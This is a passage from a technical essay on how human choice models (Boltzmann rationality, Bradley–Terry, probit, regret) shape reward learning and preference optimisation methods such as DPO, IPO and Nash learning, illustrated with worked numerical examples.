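| 10 | about 10⁻³⁹ | 90 |

The observer treats the three choices as independent evidence, although they all have the same cause. With a high β, he also thinks a mistake this large almost never happens.

Chan and colleagues found that the observer's model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of an observer who thought a person discounted the future too heavily when she actually planned only a few steps ahead.

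They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer knows the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, an observer who ignored the driver's behaviour would have a log loss of 1.386 when inferring her reward. A driver who planned seven steps ahead acted in much the same way whatever her reward, so an observer who modelled her correctly did almost no better, with a loss of 1.383. A driver who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if she valued speed highly enough and merged otherwise, which lowered the observer's loss to 0.690.

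### When fitting β helps

Ghosal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the Boltzmann model in 2022, but on the different question of whether a researcher who uses it should fit β to the person instead of leaving it at 1. They told the person which reward to pursue, observed her feedback and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer rewards they didn't know. In the simulations, they fitted β using four rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each.

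They gave simulated people the same kinds of bias that Chan and colleagues had used. With demonstrations, a fitted β led to better inferred rewards than β = 1 for myopic people and those with the extremal bias, but made no difference for optimists and pessimists. Even where fitting β helped, an observer who knew the true bias often did much better.

The two studies are compatible, as the example of the two prizes shows. Suppose that in calibration the myopic person picks the better of two prizes, 3 units apart, 65% of the time, because myopia doesn't always mislead her. The fitted β is 0.2. Using it instead of 1 cuts the log loss in the later task from 9.0 to 1.95, the sort of improvement that Ghosal and colleagues measured. But a low β makes the observer less confident in a wrong conclusion without correcting it, so the loss is still higher than the 0.69 from ignoring her choices, the sort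 of comparison that Chan and colleagues made.

Ghosal and colleagues concluded that it is safer to set β too low than too high. They proved that if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward is among those that best explain her choices, whatever β the researcher assumes. But if she makes a suboptimal choice, an upper bound on the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

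Fitting β sometimes failed. For optimists and pessimists, the best β varied from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. Some Boltzmann policies closely matched the behaviour of extremely myopic people, but nearly every candidate reward matched it equally well. A good fit to behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is right, even when the researcher has restricted the possible rewards in advance.

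Each simulated person followed a softmax with β = 1 over her own biased values, so the simulations had Boltzmann noise built in. Only one study, with seven participants, used real people. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards in a grid world, where a slippery control made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, since a program with an estimate of how bad someone is at demonstrations can ask her for comparisons instead. The study is enough to show that β differs between tasks, but it is weak evidence about how people act on their own preferences, because it was small and the researchers assigned the rewards.

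### A different β for every answer

Horter and colleagues went further and gave each comparison its own β. They were concerned with cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy. In the standard example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators make such errors consistently, a reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

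A single β can't prevent this. If three annotators in four choose the biased answer, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that answer's reward is higher by log(3)/β. Changing β changes the size of the gap but not which answer comes out ahead. Horter and colleagues therefore asked a language model to estimate the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias, and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

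where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k is how abruptly it falls there. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 has β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has β = 0.05.

When the rewards are equal, the slope of the loss is such that the quarter of choices that are correct push the correct answer's reward up in proportion to their β, and the three quarters that are biased push it down in proportion to theirs. The correct answer therefore gets the higher reward only if the β for correct choices is more than three times the β for biased ones.

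Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on nearly 30,000 questions designed to elicit biases. They fitted a reward model to labels that favoured the biased answer to varying degrees, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how often the language model chose the correct answer. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β adjusted |
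|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered the others three to one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1, as the calculation above predicts. The improvement over fixed β depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

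Horter and colleagues created the biased labels themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. Because no annotators took part, the results don't show how often real annotators are biased or whether the judge would detect their biases. The method also needs some questions with known answers. The researchers used such questions to choose k and θ, and used 20 per bias to correct the judge where it consistently got the direction wrong. They acknowledged a risk of paternalism in using a language model to overrule what people say they prefer. That risk is greater for questions of taste, where there is no correct answer to check the judge against.

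The adjusted formula is also no longer a model of choice, because β depends on which answer the annotator picked. Suppose the correct answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.9 if she picks it and 0.2 if she picks the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 0.71 and 0.45, which add up to more than one. Horter and colleagues describe the method as reweighting observations, which fits better than the idea that an annotator's rationality changes from one answer to the next.

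### What people compare

All of these studies take for granted that people are trying to choose the option with more reward. In 2022 Brad Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and others questioned this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They proposed that people who compare clips of behaviour judge regret rather than summed reward, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

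regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that an agent could still earn from a state by acting optimally.

Suppose an agent is 10 steps from its goal and each step costs 1. In one clip, it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. The regret of the first clip is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0, and the regret of the second is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. With β = 1, a logistic model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time.

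The two models can also disagree about which clip is better. In one clip, an agent picks up a coin worth 1 and so loses its chance at one worth 5. In another, the agent has nothing to collect and heads straight for the next room. The first clip has more reward, but a person who cares about good decisions would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's comparisons of clips better than summed reward did. They used the logistic curve in both models, so the comparison tests what people value in a clip, not the shape of the noise. Few other results in this literature use human choices and change only one assumption.

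If people answer by regret, a network that adds up a score for each step will fit their answers best when those scores are advantages. An action's advantage is its reward plus V* of the new state minus V* of the old one, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. When advantages are added up over a clip, the values of V* cancel except at the two ends, and the total is minus the regret. Treating the learned scores as rewards is the mistake described in the title of a 2024 paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

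Mistaking advantages for rewards may do little harm in the environment where people gave their answers, because the behaviour with the highest total advantage there also has the highest reward. This could be one reason comparisons worked so well in simulated robotics and Atari games even if people weren't adding up rewards. The mistake matters more if the environment changes, because advantages depend on what was possible in the original setting. A robot that has learned that turning left is good because the door was on the left will go the wrong way in a building with the door on the right.

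Researchers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model, an approach Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and others explored in a 2025 paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. If training and instructions can move answers towards an assumed model, a good fit in one project may depend on how its researchers briefed their annotators and may not carry over to another.

### One reward for everyone

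Raheja and Pochhi name two ways people's preferences violate the assumption of a single shared reward. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they judge different pairs by different qualities. Annotators can also want different things from one another.

An annotator can have cyclic preferences without making any errors, for example if she prefers whichever of two replies is better on at least two of three qualities.

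| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A rater comparing three replies prefers A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Each reply wins one comparison and loses one, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts that she will choose at random, although she gives the same answers every time.

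The same arithmetic applies to a group of annotators. If each row of the table is the ranking held by a third of them, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, although no individual has cyclic preferences. The fitted rewards are again equal.

Raheja and Pochhi claim that people's preferences form cycles, but the work they cite is a formal treatment of learning from such preferences. It does not count cycles in annotators' choices, so it does not show how common they are. Counting them is difficult because random errors also produce cycles. A researcher would need to ask the same person about the same three pairs several times to find out whether a cycle is stable.

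Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed group, and that this requires rankings of three or more replies. For example, suppose half the annotators in one population rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Annotators in both populations split 50–50 on every pair of replies. If each annotator judges only one pair, no amount of data will distinguish the two populations, although B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of annotators in the second.

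Asking each annotator for a full ranking would reveal the difference, but splitting the rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT researchers did, hides it again. If every ranking covers the same replies, the total loss depends only on how many annotators preferred each reply in each pair, so it is the same for both populations.

When all pairs of replies appear equally often, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed group's choices ranks the replies by total wins. This is the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. It follows from the derivative of the model's loss. With β = 1, the derivative with respect to one reply's reward is the number of comparisons the model predicts the reply will win, minus the number it actually won. At the best fit this is zero for every reply, so the predicted and actual totals match even if the win rates for individual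 pairs don't.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward for B is 0.53 higher than for A, and the reward for A is 0.99 higher than for C. Without C in the data, A would have had a higher reward than B. The inferred value of a reply depends on which other replies annotators compared it with, as in the example of the commuter and her buses.

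Training a language model on these rewards magnifies the difference. Raheja and Pochhi point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward and ignores minority preferences, a problem known as preference collapse. A penalty only reduces the problem. If the reference model gives all three replies equal probability and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the trained model gives B 99.5% of the time, although 55% of the annotators prefer A to B. B is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of annotators rank A last. But a researcher who fits a Bradley–Terry model to a mixed group adopts this voting rule, perhaps without considering any other.

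## Rival choice models and what the softmax alone provides

The obvious alternative to the logistic curve was the normal curve, or probit, which Thurstone and later Chu and Ghahramani had used. One way to find out what the softmax contributed is to ask which methods would have failed with the probit instead, and almost none of those that use pairwise comparisons would have.

### Two curves that are hard to tell apart

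The unit of reward is arbitrary, so a fair comparison requires rescaling the normal curve to match the logistic as closely as possible. The usual choice is Φ(Δ/1.702), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and Δ is the reward difference. With this scaling, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01. The last two columns of the table show the push, meaning the size of the loss's slope, when a person picks the worse option.

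| Δ | Better option wins, logistic | Better option wins, probit | Push after an upset, logistic | Push after an upset, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.999999 | 1.00 | 2.88 |

Even if the reward difference Δ were known to be exactly 1, people would have to repeat the same comparison nearly 9,000 times before the gap between the logistic's 73.1% and the probit's 72.2% reached two standard errors. In practice nobody knows Δ, and the probit also gives exactly 73.1% if Δ is slightly larger. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires several comparisons that share the same rewards. For example, if people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C equally often, the logistic predicts that they will prefer A to C 88.1% of the time, and the probit predicts 89.1%.

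Preference data for language models are badly suited to this test. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public arena where people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, or about 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each reply with only one other, once. The network has to infer everything else from similarities between replies, and the way it fits them can make a one-point difference between curves undetectable.

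Upsets between very unequal options distinguish the two models better, but careless clicks can hide the difference. At Δ = 8 the worse option wins about 3 times in 10,000 under the logistic and about once in a million under the probit, so an upset is some 260 times as probable under the logistic. If annotators click at random once in 500 comparisons, those clicks alone make the wrong option win once in 1,000, however large Δ is. That is more often than either curve predicts at Δ = 8, so a count of upsets there would mostly measure carelessness.

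In training, the logistic limits the gradient from each of these upsets to at most β, here set to 1, whereas under the probit the gradient keeps growing with the size of the apparent mistake. This gives the logistic a practical advantage on data with occasional slips, though a random-answer term like the one Christiano and colleagues used handles slips more directly and works with either curve.

The probit loss is smooth and convex, like the logistic loss. The logarithm of the normal density is a downward-opening parabola, and the logarithm of the logistic density also curves downwards everywhere. When the logarithm of a density curves downwards everywhere, so does the logarithm of its cumulative distribution. The loss is the negative of that second logarithm, so it curves upwards. Sun and colleagues write that the logistic replaced the normal curve because it fitted better and was mathematically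 convenient, but the evidence they cite comes from rating players in games such as chess.

### The cancellation needs only a difference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works because the constant for each prompt cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Nothing in that step involves the logistic. For any increasing curve F, the loss for one comparison is

−log F(λ log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − λ log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

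In the earlier example, λ was 0.1 and the two log-ratios differed by 3, so the implied reward difference was 0.3. For this difference, the logistic gives a probability of 0.574 and a loss of 0.554. The scaled probit, which could have been used without changing the derivation, gives 0.570 and 0.562.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the constant for each prompt still cancels when a related measure replaces the KL divergence as the penalty. A different function of the probability ratio then replaces the logarithm.

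The cancellation fails if annotators respond to more than the reward difference, for example if they can reject both replies as below some standard. It also fails for replies to different prompts, because each prompt has its own constant, so a developer who wants to use such comparisons needs a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing across prompts because the replies tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to judge correctly. They prove this for a broad class of reward distributions and for any choice curve that rises with the reward difference and gradually flattens, so the logistic is again only one possibility.

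### Sums into products

The softmax has more to offer when people choose among many options. With independent normal noise of spread s on each option, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = ∫ φ(t) Πⱼ Φ(t + (rᵢ − rⱼ)/s) dt

where φ is the normal density and the product runs over i's rivals. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with s chosen to match the scaled probit, this gives about 0.07, 0.25 and 0.67. The softmax gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. There is no closed formula, but a modern computer evaluates a single integral like this almost instantly, so the probit was a workable choice when Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four replies. The nested integrals that McFadden found impractical arise when the noise on different options is correlated.

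A short argument shows what only the softmax can do. Suppose that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, and that adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. By Luce's argument, each option's probability is then proportional to some weight v(r) that depends on its reward. The odds of an option worth r + c against one worth c must equal the odds of an option worth r against one worth 0, so

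v(r + c) / v(c) = v(r) / v(0)

With v(0) set to 1, this becomes v(r + c) = v(r)v(c). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, so v(r) = exp(βr) for some positive β.

Maximum-entropy IRL depends on this property. A path's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, so its weight is a product over those steps, and the algorithm can take common factors outside the sum over paths. In the simplest case, a walker has the same four moves at each of 20 steps, and each move has a fixed reward. The sum over a trillion paths then equals the sum of four exponentials, raised to the twentieth power. The backward pass of Ziebart and colleagues factors the sum over paths on a map in a similar way.

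With normal noise on every path, the integral above would contain a product over a trillion rivals, and it doesn't factor. A researcher could instead add random noise to each road segment, compute the best route, repeat this many times and count how often each route wins. This would handle overlapping routes better than the softmax, because routes that share a road would share its noise. But it yields an estimate instead of a formula, and the counts change in jumps as the rewards change, so they provide no slope for training. Applying normal noise separately to each turn would allow a backward pass but would require a numerical integral in every state.

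The softmax also lets a program compare two options without considering the others, since the odds of choosing option i over option j are exp(β(rᵢ − rⱼ)) whatever else is in the choice set. Sampling methods use this to avoid computing the partition function. The same independence property causes the red bus problem, so removing that flaw would also remove the softmax's computational advantage for large choice sets.

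### A bounded reward in place of log odds

The first prominent attempt to replace the logistic loss in preference training came from Google DeepMind. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper they had first posted in 2023, considered training a model to maximise

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − λ KL

Here y is the model's reply, y′ is a reply from the source of the comparison data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability that people prefer y to y′. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log odds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

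Log odds are unbounded, so if people in the data always prefer y₁ to y₂, the fitted reward difference is infinite, and the best policy never produces y₂, however large the penalty λ is. Such unanimity is very common in preference data, because when annotators judge each pair only once, the observed preference rate is always 0 or 100%, even if the true rate is 80%. RLHF has a separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggested that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise this model, which keeps it from reaching the extreme rewards that would fit the data best.

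Their alternative sets Ψ(p) = p, so the model maximises its average win rate. They called it identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss for one comparison is proportional to

(h − 1/(2λ))²

where h is the preferred reply's log-ratio minus the rejected reply's. Training pushes h towards a fixed target and pulls it back if it overshoots. Suppose there are two replies, the reference model gives them equal probability, and people always prefer the first. DPO ends with a probability of 1 for that reply at every value of λ. IPO gives it 0.993 at λ = 0.1, 0.622 at λ = 1 and 0.512 at λ = 10.

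The improvement comes from regularisation and has little to do with how well the logistic describes people. A probit would have failed in the same way, since it also reaches 100% only at an infinite reward difference. IPO makes no Bradley–Terry assumption, but its reward for each reply is the average win rate, which is again the Borda score. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators ranked three replies A, B, C and the rest ranked them B, C, A. If the data source produces all three equally often, B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 53%, so IPO also favours B, even though a majority prefers A. With equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, IPO gives B 74% of the probability, compared with 99.5% under the Bradley–Terry fit, but only because win rates span a narrower range than log odds. Lowering λ to 0.022 raises B's probability to the same 99.5%.

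Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with two to four options and no language model. The reference policy had no effect on DPO's result at any penalty they tried, while λ controlled how close IPO stayed to it. In a four-option problem with cyclic preferences, IPO chose an option that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose one that lost to two of the other options but beat the third 99% of the time, and the researchers attributed DPO's choice to that 99% win rate. This explanation is incomplete, because a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins when all pairs are equally common, and IPO's choice has the most. Something else, such as the sampling of pairs, must have contributed.

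### Six losses and similar results

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that fitting a reward to comparisons is a case of binary classification, for which statisticians already had many loss functions. Any of these can replace the logistic loss, and the reward difference can again be written in terms of the policy. The next table lists the six they considered, where v is the implied reward difference in favour of the chosen reply. The last two columns show the v at which each loss is lowest for a single pair, found by setting the slope to zero.

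| Loss | Formula | Existing method | 73% prefer the reply | Everyone prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−v)) | DPO | 1.0 | infinite |
| Exponential | exp(−v) | none | 0.5 | infinite |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(v))² | none | 1.0 | infinite |
| Squared | (v − 1)² | IPO | 0.46 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − v)² | none | 0.46 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | SLiC | 1 | 1 or more |

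The losses in the table differ in whether they also change the link function. The exponential and Savage losses keep the Bradley–Terry link and change only how heavily they penalize each error. Both still turn preference rates into log odds, though the exponential loss halves the scale. The squared and truncated quadratic losses replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line. (Tang and colleagues use twice the scale of the original IPO.) The hinge loss is the penalty from maximum-margin planning. The Savage loss levels off at 1 for very bad errors, so it isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues call the whole family convex. Leveling off also limits the effect of careless answers, as the 10% random-answer term does.

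They compared the losses on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges and training for 20,000 steps at each of a wide range of penalties. With every loss, quality followed much the same pattern, rising as the model moved away from its starting point and then falling as it over-optimised. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar distances from the starting point, but at different penalties, about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, another language model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well once the penalty was tuned.

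A Taylor expansion explains part of this. While the trained model is close to its reference, v is small and any smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)v + ½f″(0)v²

The middle term favours the preferred reply, and the last term keeps the model near the reference. The balance between them depends on the absolute value of f″(0)/f′(0), which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss. The logistic loss therefore needs about twice the penalty to keep the model equally close. Farther from the reference, the logistic loss still pushes the model towards the preferred reply, but with less and less force, while the squared loss pulls it back.

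This is the most direct evidence that the choice of curve hardly affects a trained language model's performance, at least on summaries judged by other models. It also helps explain why the logistic met so little resistance, because a developer who tried another loss and tuned it properly would have seen no reason to switch. Some theorists now work with the whole family of losses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), for example, analyzes the general form and treats DPO as a special case.

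### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues gave a reason to expect such results. A developer who generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward needs only the correct order. Any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choice, so the predicted preference probabilities don't have to be right. Sun and colleagues showed that a reward model that agrees with noisy annotators often enough must also order most replies correctly, provided that annotators are more accurate when the difference in true reward is larger. Both the logistic and the normal curve satisfy this condition.

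"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes training on single replies instead of pairs. An ordinary classifier predicts from one reply whether it won its comparison, and the classifier's log odds serve as the reward. Sun and colleagues found this an effective alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models. A reply that beats a weak opponent gets as much credit as one that beats a strong opponent, but with enough data these differences in opponents average out.

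Training with a KL penalty requires more than the correct order of rewards, because the best policy depends on the exponential of the reward. In the earlier example of three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model gave the best reply a probability of 0.53. Squaring the rewards to 0, 1 and 4 keeps their order but raises that probability to 0.89. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as choosing the best of several samples. In RLHF and DPO, a wrong curve can distort how much the model changes on one prompt compared with another, and a single setting of λ can't correct this everywhere.

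### Learning the curve from the data

Kallus estimated the curve from data instead of assuming its shape. Economists had worked on choice models with unknown noise since the 1970s, usually to estimate a few coefficients, and he adapted their methods to train a policy. For each candidate policy, his program computes the difference in log-ratios for every recorded comparison. It then uses the same data to estimate how often people prefer a reply at each value of that difference, and scores the policy by how well the resulting curve predicts the choices.

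With three or more replies per prompt, the rewards and the curve can be learned together because a change in one can't fully offset a change in the other, except for a change of unit. The reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and any transformation of these differences breaks that equality unless it only changes their unit. The unit stays unknown, so the developer specifies how far the policy may move from its reference instead of setting a penalty coefficient.

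In a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the curve from an exact logistic to one with a wide plateau. With the widest plateau, people chose the better action only 56% of the time when the difference was 1 on the curve's scale, but 99.9% of the time when it was 3. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. As the plateau widened, DPO's policies received less reward at the same distance from the reference policy, while the version that estimated the curve by local averaging continued to do better. A version that fitted the best non-decreasing curve to each candidate policy was less successful, but its results hardly worsened as the plateau widened.

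Here the gain does come from the link, because Kallus changed only the curve and held the permitted distance fixed. But his plateau departs from the logistic much more than the probit does. It would describe annotators who ignore small differences and notice large ones, or two groups with opposite biases. A simulation can't show whether real annotators behave this way.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the network predict a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings for each reply, instead of a single score. The probability that one reply is preferred to another is the probability that its rating is higher. If half of all readers would rate a reply 5 and half would rate it 1, the model can represent the split, whereas a single score would place the reply in the middle. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every reply's quality has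 a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. The paper uses discrete ratings because, with arbitrary continuous distributions, the preference probability has no closed formula and must be estimated by random sampling.

The paper reports gains in accuracy of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but these can't be credited to the choice model. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, but the two were built on different language models. The Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four benchmarks. A fair test would train both kinds of reward model from the same language model on the same comparisons.

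### Preferences without a score

All of these methods except the general form of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' objective give each reply its own score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and others instead proposed training a model that takes two replies as input and predicts which one people will prefer. Its predictions need not be consistent across pairs, so it can represent cyclic preferences, as *SquareχPO* (2025) notes.

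With such preferences there may be no best reply, so training needs a different goal. Munos and others treat training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose reply people prefer. Raheja and Pochhi define the solution as a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the annotators whose two-thirds majorities formed a cycle, the equilibrium is to produce each reply a third of the time.

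The equilibrium can also differ from the Bradley–Terry answer when there is no cycle. When 55% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each alternative. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy follows that majority and always produces A, while the Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count and favours B. Under the equilibrium policy, 45% of annotators therefore always get their last choice. Dropping the scalar reward removes one assumption about people but doesn't settle whose preferences should prevail.

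It also requires more computation. A developer with a reward model can find the best of 16 replies by computing 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. The opponent changes during training, and simple methods can cycle around the equilibrium without converging. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer method that converges. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one reply is than another, and without a reward function, a developer has nothing to transfer to a robot in a new building.

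Training a model through a game against itself is closer to ordinary preference training than it looks. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that one of the algorithms Munos and others proposed is equivalent to an online version of IPO, in which the model generates new replies for comparison as it learns. IPO maximises the win rate against whatever produced the other replies, so when the model itself produces them, it is playing against itself.

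### Reasons, plans and good enough approximations

Models that change the curve, or even drop the score, still treat a choice as a noisy sign of what someone prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for replacing more than the curve or the score. It acknowledges the softmax's attractions, including one justification based on how people choose and not just on an observer's ignorance. Suppose a person has habitual choice probabilities p₀, and departing from them takes effort proportional to the KL divergence from p₀. The best she can do is to choose each option with probability proportional to p₀ exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is higher when departing from habit takes less effort. This applies the calculation behind DPO to a person. It gives β a psychological meaning, but only if mental effort really follows that formula.

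Their main objection is that people systematically depart from the best option. They list framing effects, loss aversion, misjudged probabilities and anchoring on irrelevant numbers, and add that many everyday decisions are too complex for anyone to solve optimally. They also call noisy utility maximisation a plausible alternative to the Boltzmann rule, but this overstates the difference, because McFadden's result implies that the softmax is itself a model of noisy utility maximisation.

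Chan and colleagues added known biases to the model one by one in their simulations, but an observer using this approach can still be misled by biases nobody has listed. An observer that tries to learn the biases from behaviour faces the identification problem. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the possibility that a person consistently acts against her own wishes. To constrain the inference, Tan and colleagues propose resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and computation. The bounded planner of Alanqary and colleagues partly applies this idea by looking only a few steps ahead.

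Tan and colleagues also argue that a single utility can't represent everything that guides a choice. People act for reasons, such as honesty or kindness, and construct preferences from them when they need to choose. They may have no settled way of trading one value against another. Suppose an annotator picks a frank reply over a gentle one half the time, and picks a slightly improved version of the frank reply over the original 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that she will also pick the improved reply over the gentle one 88% of the time. But if she can't weigh frankness against gentleness, she may still pick the improved reply only about half the time.

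This pattern would count against the Bradley–Terry model but wouldn't prove that her values are incommensurable. Thurstone's full equation predicts something similar, because two versions of the same reply have correlated noise, which makes them easier to rank than two unlike replies. To choose between the explanations, a researcher would have to ask about her reasons or observe her choices in other contexts. The replacements that Tan and colleagues suggest include utilities with several components or a range of values, and models that learn evaluative concepts and use them as inputs to a decision.

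The defence of the softmax is that a reward model only has to be good enough for its purpose. Tang and colleagues' results support this for summaries, and Sun and colleagues' argument supports it when only the order of replies matters. A richer choice model has more parameters to learn from the same choices, which makes the identification problem worse unless the model's extra assumptions are right. A resource-rational model may also require simulating a person's planning for every candidate reward.

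Tan and colleagues accept part of this defence, since they consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test a richer model against the Bradley–Terry model on annotators' choices. The defence is weakest when most annotators make the same mistake, because no adjustment of the curve helps. In those cases a better model of why people choose as they do would be worth the effort, if researchers can check it against evidence other than the choices themselves.
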